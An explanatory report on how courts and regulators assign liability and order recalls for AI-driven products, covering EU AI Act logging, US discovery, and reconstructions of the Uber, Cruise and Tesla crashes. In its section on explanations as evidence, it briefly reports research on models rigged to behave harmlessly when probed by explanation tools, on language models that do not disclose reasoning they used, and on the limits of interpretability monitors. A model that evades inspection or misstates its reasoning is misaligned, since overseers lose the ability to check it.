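The presumption for breaking safety rules will be less useful at first, because the most relevant rules don't apply yet. The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, imposes special duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

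*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, they now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, they now apply from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonized standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

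The liability directive applies from December 9, 2026, nearly 20 months before the AI Act's rules apply to high-risk AI in products. The gap can last much longer for existing designs. Under the European Union's amended rules, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the AI Act's rules apply can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. A robot first sold in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2031 without the required logging. The exemption ends if the provider significantly changes the design, and providers and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining counts.

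The regulation also moved machinery, which probably includes the cleaning robot, to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including on logging, to the machinery rules by August 2, 2028. Road vehicles were already in that part and depend on their own safety legislation.

In the meantime, a maker whose robot records nothing has not broken the AI Act's logging rule, so the family can't use that rule to obtain a presumption. There are also no logs for the court to order the maker to disclose. The family could still rely on a breach of another mandatory rule, an obvious malfunction, or excessive difficulty in proving its case. The lack of records makes excessive difficulty easier to argue.

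Even after 2028, the logs may be gone before the family sues, because they need only be kept for six months and the family has three years to bring a claim. An injured person should therefore write to the maker soon after the accident and ask it to preserve the logs, although the effect of ignoring such a letter depends on national law.

The logs may also omit important information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper on record-keeping, argues that current logs usually cover inputs, outputs, model versions and errors. It considers this too little when people and AI work together, because many failures arise in delegation and oversight. If a remote supervisor was watching 30 cleaning robots, the family would also need to know what appeared on the supervisor's screen and when.

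### Discovery in American courts

American courts rely more on access to evidence than on presumptions. In federal court, a claimant with a plausible complaint can use *discovery*, in which each side demands evidence from the other before trial. Discovery covers any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defense, if the request is proportionate to the case. The claimant can question the maker's engineers under oath and subpoena a supplier that isn't part of the lawsuit. The EU directive doesn't guarantee either power.

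Judges protect trade secrets through *protective orders*, which might let only outside experts see the model, on a computer with no internet connection. A company's communications with its in-house lawyers are often privileged in the United States, but Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't protect them. An email in which an in-house lawyer discusses missed strollers could therefore be easier to obtain in Europe.

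If a maker disobeys a discovery order, the judge can impose sanctions, such as treating disputed facts as established or even deciding the case against the maker. The result can be similar to that of the EU presumption, but the judge has more choice about the sanction.

A separate rule, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), covers lost electronic data. It applies if a party should have preserved the data for expected litigation, failed to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavorable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. A maker that carelessly overwrites a robot's logs therefore avoids the harshest sanctions.

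Losing data is less serious if a copy survives elsewhere. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it couldn't find them. A claimant or insurer should therefore keep the damaged product, including its computer, until an expert has examined it.

American discovery usually produces more evidence than disclosure under the EU directive, but it doesn't help a claimant whose expert has every file and still can't explain the model. That claimant needs the malfunction doctrine or evidence of a better design. Under the directive, the same difficulty can lead to a presumption. A European claimant can sometimes use both systems, since a US federal court may order a company in the US to provide evidence for a lawsuit abroad.

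### Whether presumptions turn liability into insurance

One objection to the presumptions is that they make the maker an insurer. If a court presumes both the defect and the causal link, and nobody can explain the model well enough to disprove them, the maker may have to pay simply because its product was present when the harm occurred. GDV, the German insurers' association, is also concerned about how much the new law expands liability. It supports keeping the development risk defense in Germany partly because it considers the defense necessary to keep these risks insurable.

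An insurer pays whether or not the product was defective, while a claimant under the directive still has to show that a defect is likely. In recital 48, the European Union's lawmakers describe this requirement as a way to keep the division of risk fair without reversing the burden of proof. The maker can also rebut the presumption.

The compensation rule can greatly change how many injured people are paid. Suppose robots injure 100 people. The evidence puts the chance of a defect at 80% in 30 cases and at 20% in the other 70, so defects caused about 24 + 14 = 38 of the injuries. An insurer would pay all 100 people. A court that presumes a defect whenever one is more likely than not would compensate 30 people, about 6 of whom were not hurt by a defect. The maker would still pay for fewer injuries than its defects caused. If the court required a probability of 90%, the maker would pay nobody.

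The objection is more convincing when all the cases look alike, as they may with a frozen model. If fleet statistics show a 55% chance that a defect caused the injury in each of the 100 cases, and nobody has better evidence, the maker pays for all 100 injuries although defects caused only about 55. If the chance is 45%, the maker pays for none. The maker can avoid paying for all 100 by recording enough to tell the accidents apart, such as which strollers rolled into the robot's path.

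## Finding out why a learned system acted as it did

A maker can tell one accident from another only if the product kept a record. Cars often keep several records of a crash. These records differ in what they contain, how long they last and who can read them.

| Record | Contents | Period covered | Usual reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, throttle, braking, seat belts, airbags | Seconds around a crash | Anyone with a commercial reading tool and the owner's consent or a court order |
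| Data storage system for automated driving | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency maneuver | Months of use | Investigators, through a standard port |
| Full log | Sensor recordings, detected objects, predicted paths, commands | Up to the whole trip | The maker, or an expert with its software |

An *event data recorder* is a small memory device, usually in the airbag controller. Under US rules it stores data from the five seconds before a crash, and a 2024 amendment lengthens this to 20 seconds for future vehicles. It could show that the car with the weak low-sun detector never braked, but not whether the detector had found the pedestrian. It might also have recorded nothing, because hitting a person may not slow a car enough to trigger it.

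A *data storage system for automated driving* mainly shows whether a person or the automated system was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires it to hold at least 2,500 time-stamped entries, roughly six months of use, before overwriting the oldest.

Only the full log records how the software interpreted the scene. The developer usually decides how long to keep it, and a car may delete its own copy after uploading it. Investigators have worried for years about depending on the developer for this data. In 2018 Jim Hall, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, suggested that the agency might need a law protecting its access to such data (Fortune, 2018). Aircraft flight recorders already had that protection.

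To rerun a crash, an investigator needs, in addition to the log, the exact software release with its weights, the map, the sensors' calibration and the vehicle's settings. If the product keeps learning, the investigator needs a copy of the model as it was at the moment of the accident.

### What the system perceived, why it acted, and what would have helped

An investigator can ask what the system perceived, why it chose its action, and whether a different design would have avoided the harm, and each question needs different evidence. If the low-sun car's log lists no pedestrian among the detected objects, it shows that the system did not detect the person. The reason the detector missed the person lies in its weights and training, and may have no short explanation. But an expert can test, without knowing anything about the weights, whether slowing down in glare would have prevented the collision.

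On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. It was the first fatal collision between an automated test car and a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system perceived. The Volvo's own control modules had kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, but Uber's system had recorded the whole trip.

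| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
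| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors worked, and the system detected the woman more than five seconds before the car hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily toward the car's lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

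Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second before emergency braking, because it was worried about false alarms. When the software finally predicted a collision, this pause delayed its response. After the pause, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

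Most of this explanation concerns programmed rules. A learned model may have produced the unstable classifications, but the surrounding software turned them into a wrong prediction. You don't need to know why the classifier switched between "vehicle" and "bicycle" to see that discarding an object's history each time its classification changed was dangerous.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough check of what a better prediction was worth. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 meters away and moving at about 20 meters per second. Uber's settings limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. During that time the car would have covered about 26 meters and slowed to 15 m/s. It would then have needed another

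15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 meters

to stop, or about 42 meters in all. A correct prediction at that moment would therefore have left just enough room. At 1.2 seconds the car was only about 22 meters away, and Uber's settings made a stop impossible.

The car already had another alternative, a Volvo automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. In the simulations, the car avoided her 17 times and hit her at less than 10 mph the other three times. Volvo had an interest in this result, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and the pedestrian walked in a straight line. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies, but after the crash Uber changed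 its radars' frequency and kept Volvo's braking on.

The NTSB named the test operator in the driver's seat, not the software, as the probable cause. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. The agency looks for ways to prevent accidents and doesn't assign liability, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts can admit investigators' separate factual reports, such as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe car, so a claimant can use the data but not the agency's conclusions.

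### Rerunning the crash

A log shows what happened on one occasion. To find out which factors affected the outcome, an investigator has to run the software again under controlled conditions.

In a *replay*, the investigator feeds recorded sensor data back through the software. The first run should use the exact software release that was running in the crash and should reproduce the failure. If it doesn't, something is missing, perhaps the right map or the times at which data reached the computer, and later runs will be of little use. A successful replay shows that the software responds this way to these data, which makes a momentary computer fault an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show why the software responds this way.

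Replay also becomes unreliable once the car behaves differently than it did in the recording, because the recording shows the street only from where the car was. If another software release brakes a second earlier, the car should be farther back, and the recorded images no longer match its position. From that point, a simulator has to generate the images and the other road users' reactions. Both sides in a lawsuit can then argue about the simulator's accuracy instead of the car's behavior.

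A more informative test changes one element of the scene. Suppose an expert replays the low-sun crash 200 times with small random variations in the sensor data, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 164 runs. The expert then removes the glare from the images, and the misses fall to 6. The drop suggests that glare caused the failure, but the editing might have helped the detector by changing the images in some other way. To check, the expert should process the images with the same editing tool but leave the glare in. If the detector still misses the pedestrian in about 160 runs, the editing tool itself did not cause the drop.

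Such an experiment can show that glare made the difference in this scene, but not how often the detector fails in glare on other streets. It also fails if the change is unrealistic, since a model may react strangely to a pedestrian with no shadow. And it can miss a cause when a scene has several, each sufficient on its own. If the pedestrian also wore dark clothing, removing the glare might change nothing, even though glare alone would have caused a miss.

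An investigator can also replace the output of one part of the software, for example by giving the planning software the pedestrian's true position instead of the detector's output. If the car then stops, the planner could have handled a correct detection. If it still hits the pedestrian, a better detector alone would not have prevented the crash. Gerstenecker and colleagues simulated driving models that failed even when given exact positions. This test is difficult with an end-to-end model, which may have no separate list of objects to correct.

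Makers more often replace the whole software release. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is good evidence that a safer system was possible six months later, but it doesn't isolate the defect, because Uber had changed how the software kept an object's history, how it predicted pedestrians' paths and how it braked in emergencies. The NTSB also relied on Uber for the result. A claimant would want to rerun the simulation with each change added separately, and with people who cross at other speeds.

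Swapping components to find the cause of a crash can produce more than one correct answer. If replacing the detector alone would have prevented the crash, and so would replacing the planner alone, it makes little sense to argue about which was *the* cause. Either result is enough for a court deciding whether the maker could have avoided the harm.

### A collision the car misjudged

Investigators had to explain two events a few seconds apart in the Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

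Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Exponent examined the recordings frame by frame, inspected the car and interviewed Cruise's staff. It found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

The car dragged the woman because its software misjudged where she had hit it. After an impact, the software used the object's last tracked position to work out where the car had been hit. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she had hit the side. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

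The car was already in the outermost lane, where that maneuver should have ended, but the lane's edge was mislabeled on the map, so the software looked for another place to stop. The car finally stopped because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which triggered a protective mode. The system had not recognized that a person was underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

According to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was the software's mistaken identification of a side impact, and the map error was a contributing factor. Correcting either error might have kept the car still that night. The distinction makes sense because a correct map would not prevent the same mistake on another street, where the car might be in an inner lane. Exponent also found that the software had repeatedly lost its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but that this did not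 affect the decision to move, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

The first impact is more disputed. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had requested full braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed in its lane. It sent the command 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses the 0.78-second figure to argue that the car had enough time.

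Koopman has the better argument on this point. The Nissan hit the woman in view of the Cruise car's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. A car that started braking then would have had 2.1 seconds more than Exponent itself calculated it needed. It is harder to say whether the car should have expected her to end up in its lane. Exponent estimated that a human driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake from that speed, or at least 3.1 seconds in all. Even a prompt driver would therefore have hit her, but a computer that reacts in a fraction of a second could have avoided her. The log can't be used to settle whether the law should compare the car with a human driver or with such a computer.

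Koopman also points out that the Cruise car had earlier accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a prediction based on machine learning indicated that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the possible defect, which was in how the car used it. The higher speed left less time to react when the Nissan hit her, and Koopman argues that the acceleration may have violated California's rule on slowing for pedestrians in a crosswalk.

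All of this rests on evidence that Cruise supplied. Koopman recommends reading the published analyses as the most favorable picture Cruise could present, and notes that they mention no systematic effort to preserve the vehicle's configuration or communication logs. According to Fortune (2024), the internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening. The car sent them a 3-second video within seconds and a 14-second video a few minutes later, but both ended before the dragging, so anyone who saw only those clips would not have known to investigate it.

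### Similar events in the fleet

A replay explains one crash. An investigator can search the fleet's records for similar scenes to find out whether that crash was a freak event. Cruise's chief executive called the San Francisco crash an "extremely rare event". That may have been true of a pedestrian being thrown in from the next lane, but it is weaker evidence of how often Cruise's cars misjudged where they had been hit, which a search could have counted directly. The federal investigation covered a broader pattern. According to NHTSA's file on Cruise, the agency had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

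A fleet search can show that a weakness is real and roughly how common it is, but it can't prove that the weakness caused a particular accident. It can also miss the most serious failures. Many logging systems save a recording when the car brakes hard, but a car won't brake for a pedestrian it never detected. A search of these recordings would find near misses in which the detector worked late, but not those in which it failed completely. The maker can reduce this problem by saving random stretches of ordinary driving and checking them with a better detector that runs offline.

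American courts generally admit evidence of other accidents only if they are substantially similar to the one at issue, so the parties will argue about what counts as similar. After losing *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that the trial judge had wrongly admitted evidence of dissimilar accidents. If the model is frozen, the accidents must obviously involve the same release, but two crashes on the same release can still have different causes. An expert who claims a pattern should describe the shared conditions before searching for other accidents, and then show that changing those conditions in a replay changes the outcome.

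### Tracing behavior to training data

If a replay has shown that glare causes a detector to miss pedestrians, the next step is to check whether a gap in the training data is responsible. The most direct test is to change the data, retrain the model and measure the effect. An expert might add 50,000 recordings of pedestrians in low sun and train several new detectors with different starting weights. If all of them do much better in glare than detectors retrained on the original data, that is convincing evidence that the lack of such recordings caused the misses. Few claimants could afford this test or run it without the maker's help.

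*Influence functions* offer a cheaper estimate. They approximate how the error on one scene would change if training had given slightly more weight to a particular example. For a model with a single weight, the formula is

influence ≈ −(gₛ × gₑ) / H

where gₛ and gₑ are the slopes of the error on the crash scene and on the training example, and H is the curvature of the total training error. If gₛ = −2, gₑ = 3 and H = 6, the influence is +1. Giving the example more weight would have increased the error in the crash scene, so the example was harmful. In a real model, the slopes become long lists of numbers and H an enormous table that software can only approximate.

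In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence-function estimates with the results of actual retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. A more basic problem is that these methods can rank only examples in the training data. They might identify a mislabeled toddler in a robot lawnmower's training images, but they can't identify missing images, such as those of pedestrians in low sun. Influence scores are best used to choose which examples to remove or relabel before a retraining test.

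### Explanations as evidence

Other tools are meant to explain a model's choice directly. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. If the map for the low-sun crash highlighted the glare, a jury might find the map very persuasive.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can be trusted. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some popular methods still produced almost the same maps, so those maps could not have been explaining the learned behavior. Other methods passed the test, which shows that their maps depend on the weights but not that they correctly identify a cause.

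A maker could also deceive an explanation tool. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with two tools that explain a model's decision by feeding the model many altered inputs. The models built for the study discriminated by race on real data but behaved harmlessly on the altered inputs, so the tools' explanations gave little sign of the discrimination. An expert should therefore check an explanation on realistic inputs, preferably the recorded scene itself.

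A model's explanation in words can be easy to read and still be unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints in questions and identified cases where language models had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases on average. Newer models may do better, but a robot's stated reason for braking does not by itself show why it braked.

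*Interpretability* research examines a model's internal activity instead of asking it for reasons. The strongest experiments change that activity and observe the result. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity that appears when the detector processes glare. If suppressing the pattern makes the detector find the pedestrian, and suppressing random patterns of the same size does not, the pattern probably contributed to the miss. This experiment uses the same reasoning as removing glare from the image, but changes the model's activity instead. Its result can still be misleading, because suppression may push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

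Researchers have made progress in interpreting large language models. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, so the company's interpretability team is shifting toward safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. He added that Anthropic's production systems include monitors based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Neel Nanda describes a similar change in his team's work at Google DeepMind in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

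A tool can be good enough for monitoring and still be weak evidence in court. A tool that is right 80% of the time may be worth running as a monitor if people review what it flags. In a trial about one crash, the court needs to know whether the tool's explanation of that crash is among the 20% that are wrong, and it usually has no independent way to check.

American federal judges admit expert testimony only if the expert has used reliable methods and applied them properly. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether other specialists accept it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a June collection of early interpretability results, asks readers to treat them like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. An expert who relied on such a result would struggle under cross-examination. A replay with one element changed is much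 easier to defend because the other side can repeat it. Explanation tools are still useful for deciding which replays to run.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The 2025 Tesla trial showed how much a jury can decide without knowing how a model works internally. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. While he searched for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

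The plaintiffs first had to find key records of the crash, which Tesla told them for years it did not have. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the plaintiffs enlisted a hacker to decode a chip from the car. Working from a forensic copy, he took only minutes to find the data, which the car's computer had marked for deletion. According to a passage of the report quoted by FlowingData (2025), he also confirmed that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision moments after it happened. Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had the data.

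The plaintiffs' lawyers used the recovered data to make an augmented video of the crash, which they called their most important evidence in a CBS report quoted by Pixel Envy. Before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported their argument that the data showed Autopilot had detected the Tahoe but had not warned the driver. This claim undermines one possible defense, that nothing on the car could have recognized the obstacle.

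The design-defect claim in Benavides v. Tesla depended on what Tesla could have built instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs cited as missing. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads like the one in this case, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, or made the car brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. A jury can consider all three without knowing how Autopilot's networks produced their outputs.

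Showing that the crash was avoidable still required evidence about the driver as well as the software. An expert can use recorded data to test whether automatic braking would have stopped the car in time. But blocking Autopilot would have helped only if McGee had then paid more attention to the road or had not reached for the phone, and replaying the data cannot establish how McGee would have behaved.

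In its brief, the Chamber disputes avoidability on other grounds, arguing that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the maker built it. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. The Chamber also argues that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. These are serious objections to the braking proposal, but they are weaker against blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, since that would not make the car brake for nonexistent hazards.

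On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

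Tesla then asked for a new trial, partly because it considered the evidence about the missing data prejudicial. The complaint has some merit, because evidence that a company failed to produce its records can make a jury angry without showing that the car was defective. But the plaintiffs also needed to explain where their crash data came from and why the jury should trust that data. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

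Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On July 9, 2026, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

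## How a vehicle recall is decided

Seven years after the Key Largo crash, the parties were still in court. A recall has to come much sooner because other cars are running the same software in the meantime. American law therefore lets NHTSA act without knowing why a product failed, although in practice manufacturers make most recall decisions themselves.

### From a report to an investigation

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) receives more than 6,000 complaints from the public each month, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Manufacturers also send it regular data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. Staff rank each possible defect by how badly it could hurt someone, whether a driver would notice it in time, and how often it occurs. In the general version of this ranking, a problem that gives no warning and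 could kill is rated red at every frequency except the lowest, where it is rated yellow. A problem that causes only minor injuries is never rated red.

The ranking suits learned defects, since a pedestrian gets no warning that a car's detector is weak in low sun. The data are less useful for these defects because worn parts show up in warranty claims and spare-part sales, but a bad prediction doesn't lead anyone to order a new part. When a robotaxi company owns its fleet, there are also no individual car owners to file complaints. For these defects, NHTSA depends more on the news and on the crash reports it requires from companies that run automated vehicles.

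NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) may open an investigation after a single incident. On October 17, 2025, it began investigating Waymo because of one media report that a driverless car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it while children were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. NHTSA opened another investigation five days after a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

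Both investigations began as a *preliminary evaluation*, in which ODI sends the maker a list of questions, called an information request, and analyzes the answers. Undated NHTSA slides give a four-month target for this stage. ODI can then close the case or upgrade it to an *engineering analysis*, which has a 12-month target. During this stage, ODI may run its own tests and question rival makers. If ODI finds enough evidence of a safety defect and the maker still hasn't started a recall, a panel of NHTSA experts may review the case before ODI sends a letter requesting one.

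The maker can refuse to recall the vehicle. To force a recall, NHTSA must hear the maker's objections, formally decide that the defect exists, and order the recall. If the maker ignores the order, the Justice Department can sue.

### Why most recalls are called voluntary

In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 safety recalls but needed only 88 formal investigations, because makers often started a recall after informal discussions. A maker that knows of a safety defect has a legal duty to report and remedy it, so the common term "voluntary recall" is somewhat misleading. It means only that nobody ordered the recall. NHTSA uses the term "influenced recall" when a maker starts one at the agency's urging.

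A manufacturer can agree to a "voluntary" recall under pressure from regulators, as Tesla did with Full Self-Driving Beta. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) states that NHTSA raised concerns about four driving behaviors on January 25, 2023, and asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on February 7 to a voluntary recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Carsales' *Tesla recalls 362,000 vehicles* (2023) incorrectly reported that NHTSA had ordered the recall. Krisher's *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (2023) more accurately says that regulators had "pressured" the company.

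A recall formally begins when the maker files a *Part 573 report*, named after a part of the federal regulations. The maker must file it within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. The report describes the defect, the affected vehicles, the risk and the planned remedy.

That deadline is hard to apply to software that a company constantly improves. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a driverless car that hit the back of a bus on March 23, 2023. Cruise had updated every car by March 25 and decided on March 29 to file a report. Waymo took much longer in another case. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), dated May 12, 2025, covers software older than a release of November 7, 2024. A company in this position could argue that it was only improving its driving software and concluded later that the old behavior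 was a defect. NHTSA could answer that engineers who fix a danger have usually noticed it already. If the agency suspects a late report, it can open a *timeliness query*.

The maker must notify owners within 60 days of the report. It must then send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, according to the agency's May 2026 letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). If NHTSA doubts that the remedy works or that owners received proper notice, it can open a *recall query*, an investigation of the recall.

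### How many failures make a defect

Three appeals that General Motors fought in the 1970s still largely define what counts as a defect and as an unreasonable risk to safety.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit considered pickup truck wheels that broke. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes the careless use a maker can expect. Failures from ordinary age and wear don't count. For a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government doesn't have to show why the part failed, but the maker can defend itself by proving that owners abused the part in ways nobody could have foreseen.

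The court held that a "significant" number of failures need only be more than trivial, judged by the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. A government statistician had projected that owners could report 1,503 failures among the 810,000 of these wheels that GM had installed, or about 1 in 540. The court still sent the case back for trial because some owners had loaded their trucks very heavily.

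In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, GM accepted that a steering part in old Cadillacs was defective but denied that it was dangerous. The part failed mostly in slow maneuvers such as parking. GM's expert predicted one incapacitating injury and one lesser injury over the remaining life of about 40,000 cars. The court still ruled for the government because GM had sold six times as many replacements for these models as for those of adjacent years, and the part had failed while people were driving, leaving them unable to steer.

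Later in 1977, the D.C. Circuit went further in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (*Carburetors*). Badly fitted carburetor plugs could let gasoline spill onto the engine, and GM knew of at least 665 fires. GM predicted at most three more injuries, since most of the cars were already off the road. The court replied that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonable when the defect was established, the danger was serious and more fires were certain.

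In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a case about cars that skidded under braking, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia confirmed that more than a trivial number of failures shifts the burden of proof to the maker. GM met that burden, and the government lost.

### The 2016 guidance on automated vehicles

NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply these rulings to automated driving. It considers software, including later updates and the "data used to operate computers", to be motor vehicle equipment. That wording seems broad enough to cover a model's weights, whose status under the EU's liability directive is less clear.

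Drawing on *Wheels*, NHTSA maintains that it can find a defect from a product's performance record without an engineering explanation. It also maintains that if it knows the root cause, it can find a defect even if no failure has occurred.

The guidance doesn't settle what counts as knowing the root cause. Suppose replays show that glare makes a detector miss pedestrians, but nobody can explain how the model reacts to glare. NHTSA could reasonably call glare the cause and demand a recall before anyone is hurt. The maker would reply that glare is only the condition that exposes the fault. *Carburetors* supports NHTSA's position, because the court wanted recalls to prevent injuries rather than follow them.

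Under NHTSA's guidance, a driver-assistance system that lets the driver give up control may also be defective if it doesn't account for the driver being distracted when they need to take over. Failing to supply secure updates can also be a defect if it creates a safety risk. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and NHTSA can change its view without notice.

### Rare errors that every car shares

A part's failure rate is the share of copies that break. Cars running the same frozen model all have the same weakness, so the model's failure rate depends on how often they encounter the situation that exposes it.

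After the dragging in San Francisco, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported. At that rate, a small fleet might go years without another case, but a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would have one every 5 to 50 weeks. Even with the same software, the number of injuries in the larger fleet would be much harder to call trivial.

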